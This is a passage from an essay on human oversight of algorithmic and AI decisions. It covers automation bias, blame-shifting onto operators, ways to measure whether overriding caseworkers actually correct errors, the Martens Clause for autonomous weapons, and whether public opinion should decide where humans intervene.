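The analysis covers 516 tasks, so it seems to include nearly all of them, even those in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct answer. In those tasks, a cadet who kept the answer was not rejecting the AI's advice.

Rejecting good advice can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

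Ben Green makes the most thorough case against the premise that humans can exercise control. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people can't reliably do what any of these policies expect of them. Police in London believed a face recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges do overrule algorithms, but often to detain people the algorithm would have released, and they tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

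Green thinks the task is close to impossible. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to notice when it is wrong. Explaining the algorithm's reasoning may not help, because some studies have found that explanations make people trust wrong recommendations more. Green mentions an exception, a child welfare office in Pennsylvania where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. His evidence therefore supports testing each arrangement more than assuming that oversight always fails.

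### Blame without control

Green also objects that human oversight protects the people who chose the system from blame. Detroit police once arrested a man because of a face recognition match that was plainly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives deserved some blame, but they hadn't chosen the system.

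In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, even with little control over it, and so protect the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated planes. One of them pulled the nose up, which made the plane stall. At times the nose was so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The plane hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze.

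News reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. The pilots did make a basic mistake, and a calmer crew could have saved the plane. But Elish points out that the manufacturer already knew ice could block these sensors and had begun replacing them on other planes. Under the certification rules she describes, an autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so only the pilot can officially have failed when it hands over a confusing emergency on schedule.

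Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a machine that gave cancer patients huge overdoses of radiation in the 1980s. Its operators mostly escaped blame because they had no way of seeing the fault, and because investigators had traced the accidents to the software by the time the press covered them. Blame therefore seems to fall most easily on people who look as if they could have intervened.

A law that requires a human at approval or interruption puts someone in that position. It may also stay popular when it fails, because the public blames each accident on a careless operator rather than a badly designed job, as the study of shared driving by Awad and colleagues suggests. Having a person supervise a car may satisfy the law and voters even when that person has too little time to take over and protect anyone.

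### Making oversight work

Supporters of human oversight can reply that these failures have known causes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overseers make their own judgment before they see the software's, and give reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing. It also recommends training them with cases known to be wrong, checking a sample of the decisions they agreed with, and making sure overriding the software doesn't harm their careers. Green accepts that asking for a preliminary judgment can help, but notes that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

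Time is easier to regulate than attention. If a welfare agency's caseworkers had to spend at least ten minutes on each refusal, one caseworker could review at most 48 in an eight-hour day, and an agency with 480 refusals a day would need at least ten caseworkers. The rule wouldn't guarantee that they read carefully, but it would stop the agency from giving all 480 to one person. People who demand human approval would also see how much it costs.

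Regulators could also measure how often humans override the software. Some official guidance already treats a human who almost never disagrees with the software as a sign that the decisions are really automated. But the override rate alone is a poor measure. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions to pay or refuse a claim, and 50 are wrong.

| | Caseworker A | Caseworker B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions overridden | 60 | 60 |
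| Wrong decisions corrected | 40 | 5 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 20 | 55 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 30 | 100 |

Both caseworkers override 6% of decisions, but A removes 20 mistakes overall and B adds 50. To tell them apart, the agency could slip in old cases whose correct answer it already knows. If it finds that most of its caseworkers are like B, it should retrain them, redesign the job or stop asking them to approve decisions.

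People may also exercise better control at a different stage from the one the public first asks for. The Singapore document cites measurements by Anthropic which suggest that experienced users of AI agents approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching for trouble. This may suit software whose mistakes a user can undo, but it would be reckless for a drone. A law that required approval everywhere because voters favored it would prevent this shift even where it helped.

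These replies save the premise about control only if the law requires oversight to work. Under a rule that says "A human must approve each refusal", an agency could still hire caseworkers like B. Green proposes that agencies should show that their oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, which would prevent this.

### The Martens Clause

Public opinion may have a formal role in the law of war. The Martens Clause, named after a Russian delegate to the 1899 Hague peace conference, says that in situations no treaty covers, people remain protected by the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". According to *The Martens Clause, Principles of Humanity, and Dictates of Public Conscience* (2017), the Nuremberg judgments relied on the clause, the International Court of Justice has addressed it, and many later treaties repeat it.

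No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so campaigners have turned to the clause. In *Heed the Call* (2018), Human Rights Watch argued that states should ban these weapons because they would violate it. Its evidence included several surveys in which majorities opposed the weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross still uses the clause's language, warning in March 2026 that without clear limits on autonomous weapons, future practice could undermine the dictates of public conscience (ICRC, 2026).

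Lawyers disagree about what the clause does. On a broad reading, a weapon could be unlawful because it offends the public conscience, even if it breaks no other rule. On a narrower reading, the clause is only a reminder to states that customary law still applies in cases that treaties don't cover. Polls could matter a great deal on the broad reading but very little on the narrow one. According to a post on the committee's blog, ICRC (2017), many people reject the broad reading because it is hard to find out what the public conscience dictates.

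Opinion polls capture only part of conscience, as Horowitz and Carpenter agree. Carpenter's point about usefulness applies here too, because someone who opposes a weapon only because it costs too much isn't consulting her conscience. It's also unclear whose conscience counts. The people most at risk from autonomous weapons live in war zones, and the survey by Jungherr and colleagues, like most others, did not include countries at war. The Ipsos poll covered far more countries, but it asked about using the weapons at all, so even on the broad reading it would support a ban better than a rule about the stage at which a human must act.

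### Democracy, rights and lives

The clause applies only to war, so a law about hospitals or welfare agencies needs a more general reason to follow public opinion. Millar and Moon argue that decisions about new weapons are a matter of democratic concern, and that the public should help define meaningful human control. The same reasoning applies to civilian uses. How much accuracy to give up to have a person decide on parole is largely a question of values, so an engineer's answer deserves no more weight than a bus driver's. Citizens also pay for these systems and live under them.

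One objection is that a majority can't decide what each person is owed. Suppose 80% of voters would let software reject asylum claims with no appeal. Hardly any of them will ever claim asylum, so almost none of them would lose anything by agreeing. Green argues that some uses of algorithms, such as predictive policing, violate basic rights, and that neither better accuracy nor better oversight would make them acceptable. Presumably public approval wouldn't either. The usual democratic answer is that rights guarantee a minimum, such as a fair chance to contest a serious decision, and that voters may require more human involvement than this but not less.

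Another objection is that voters don't know how well human oversight works. Someone who tells a pollster that a caseworker should approve every refusal is probably not picturing caseworker B. One answer is to let the public choose the goals and let experts work out which stage of intervention best serves those goals. This would suit people who want a human there to prevent mistakes, but not people for whom having a human decide is itself the goal.

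Following public opinion can also lead to more deaths. Suppose software that adjusts drug doses in a hospital leads to 30 avoidable deaths a year, and requiring a nurse to approve every change raises this to 42 because of delays and mistaken overrides. A public that insists on the nurse's approval is choosing 12 extra deaths a year, probably without knowing it. Many would drop the demand if they knew, judging by how people responded to information about risk in the drone experiment. Others would keep it, and it's hard to say what entitles them to impose that risk on patients who disagree.

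Disgust can even stop a technology before anyone learns whether it saves lives. The Pentagon once planned a market in which traders would bet on political events in the Middle East. In 2003, US senators called it "grotesque" and the Pentagon quickly dropped it, so nobody found out whether it could have helped to predict attacks. Weijers (2020) discusses the case in *"Just wrong," "disgusting," "grotesque"*, a chapter on how to deal with public rejection of technologies that might save lives.

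But ignoring public opinion can also lead to deaths, because people can refuse to use a system they don't accept. Suppose ordinary cars kill 100 people a year for every million drivers, self-driving cars with no override kill 40, and self-driving cars with an override kill 50, because owners sometimes grab the wheel at the wrong moment. In a country with a million drivers, 200,000 would buy the car with no override, while 600,000 would buy the one with an override. The rest would keep their ordinary cars.

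| Self-driving car on sale | Deaths in self-driving cars | Deaths in ordinary cars | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 0.2 × 40 = 8 | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | 88 |
| With an override | 0.6 × 50 = 30 | 0.4 × 100 = 40 | 70 |

A regulator who looked only at the safety of each car would ban the override, and 18 more people would die each year.
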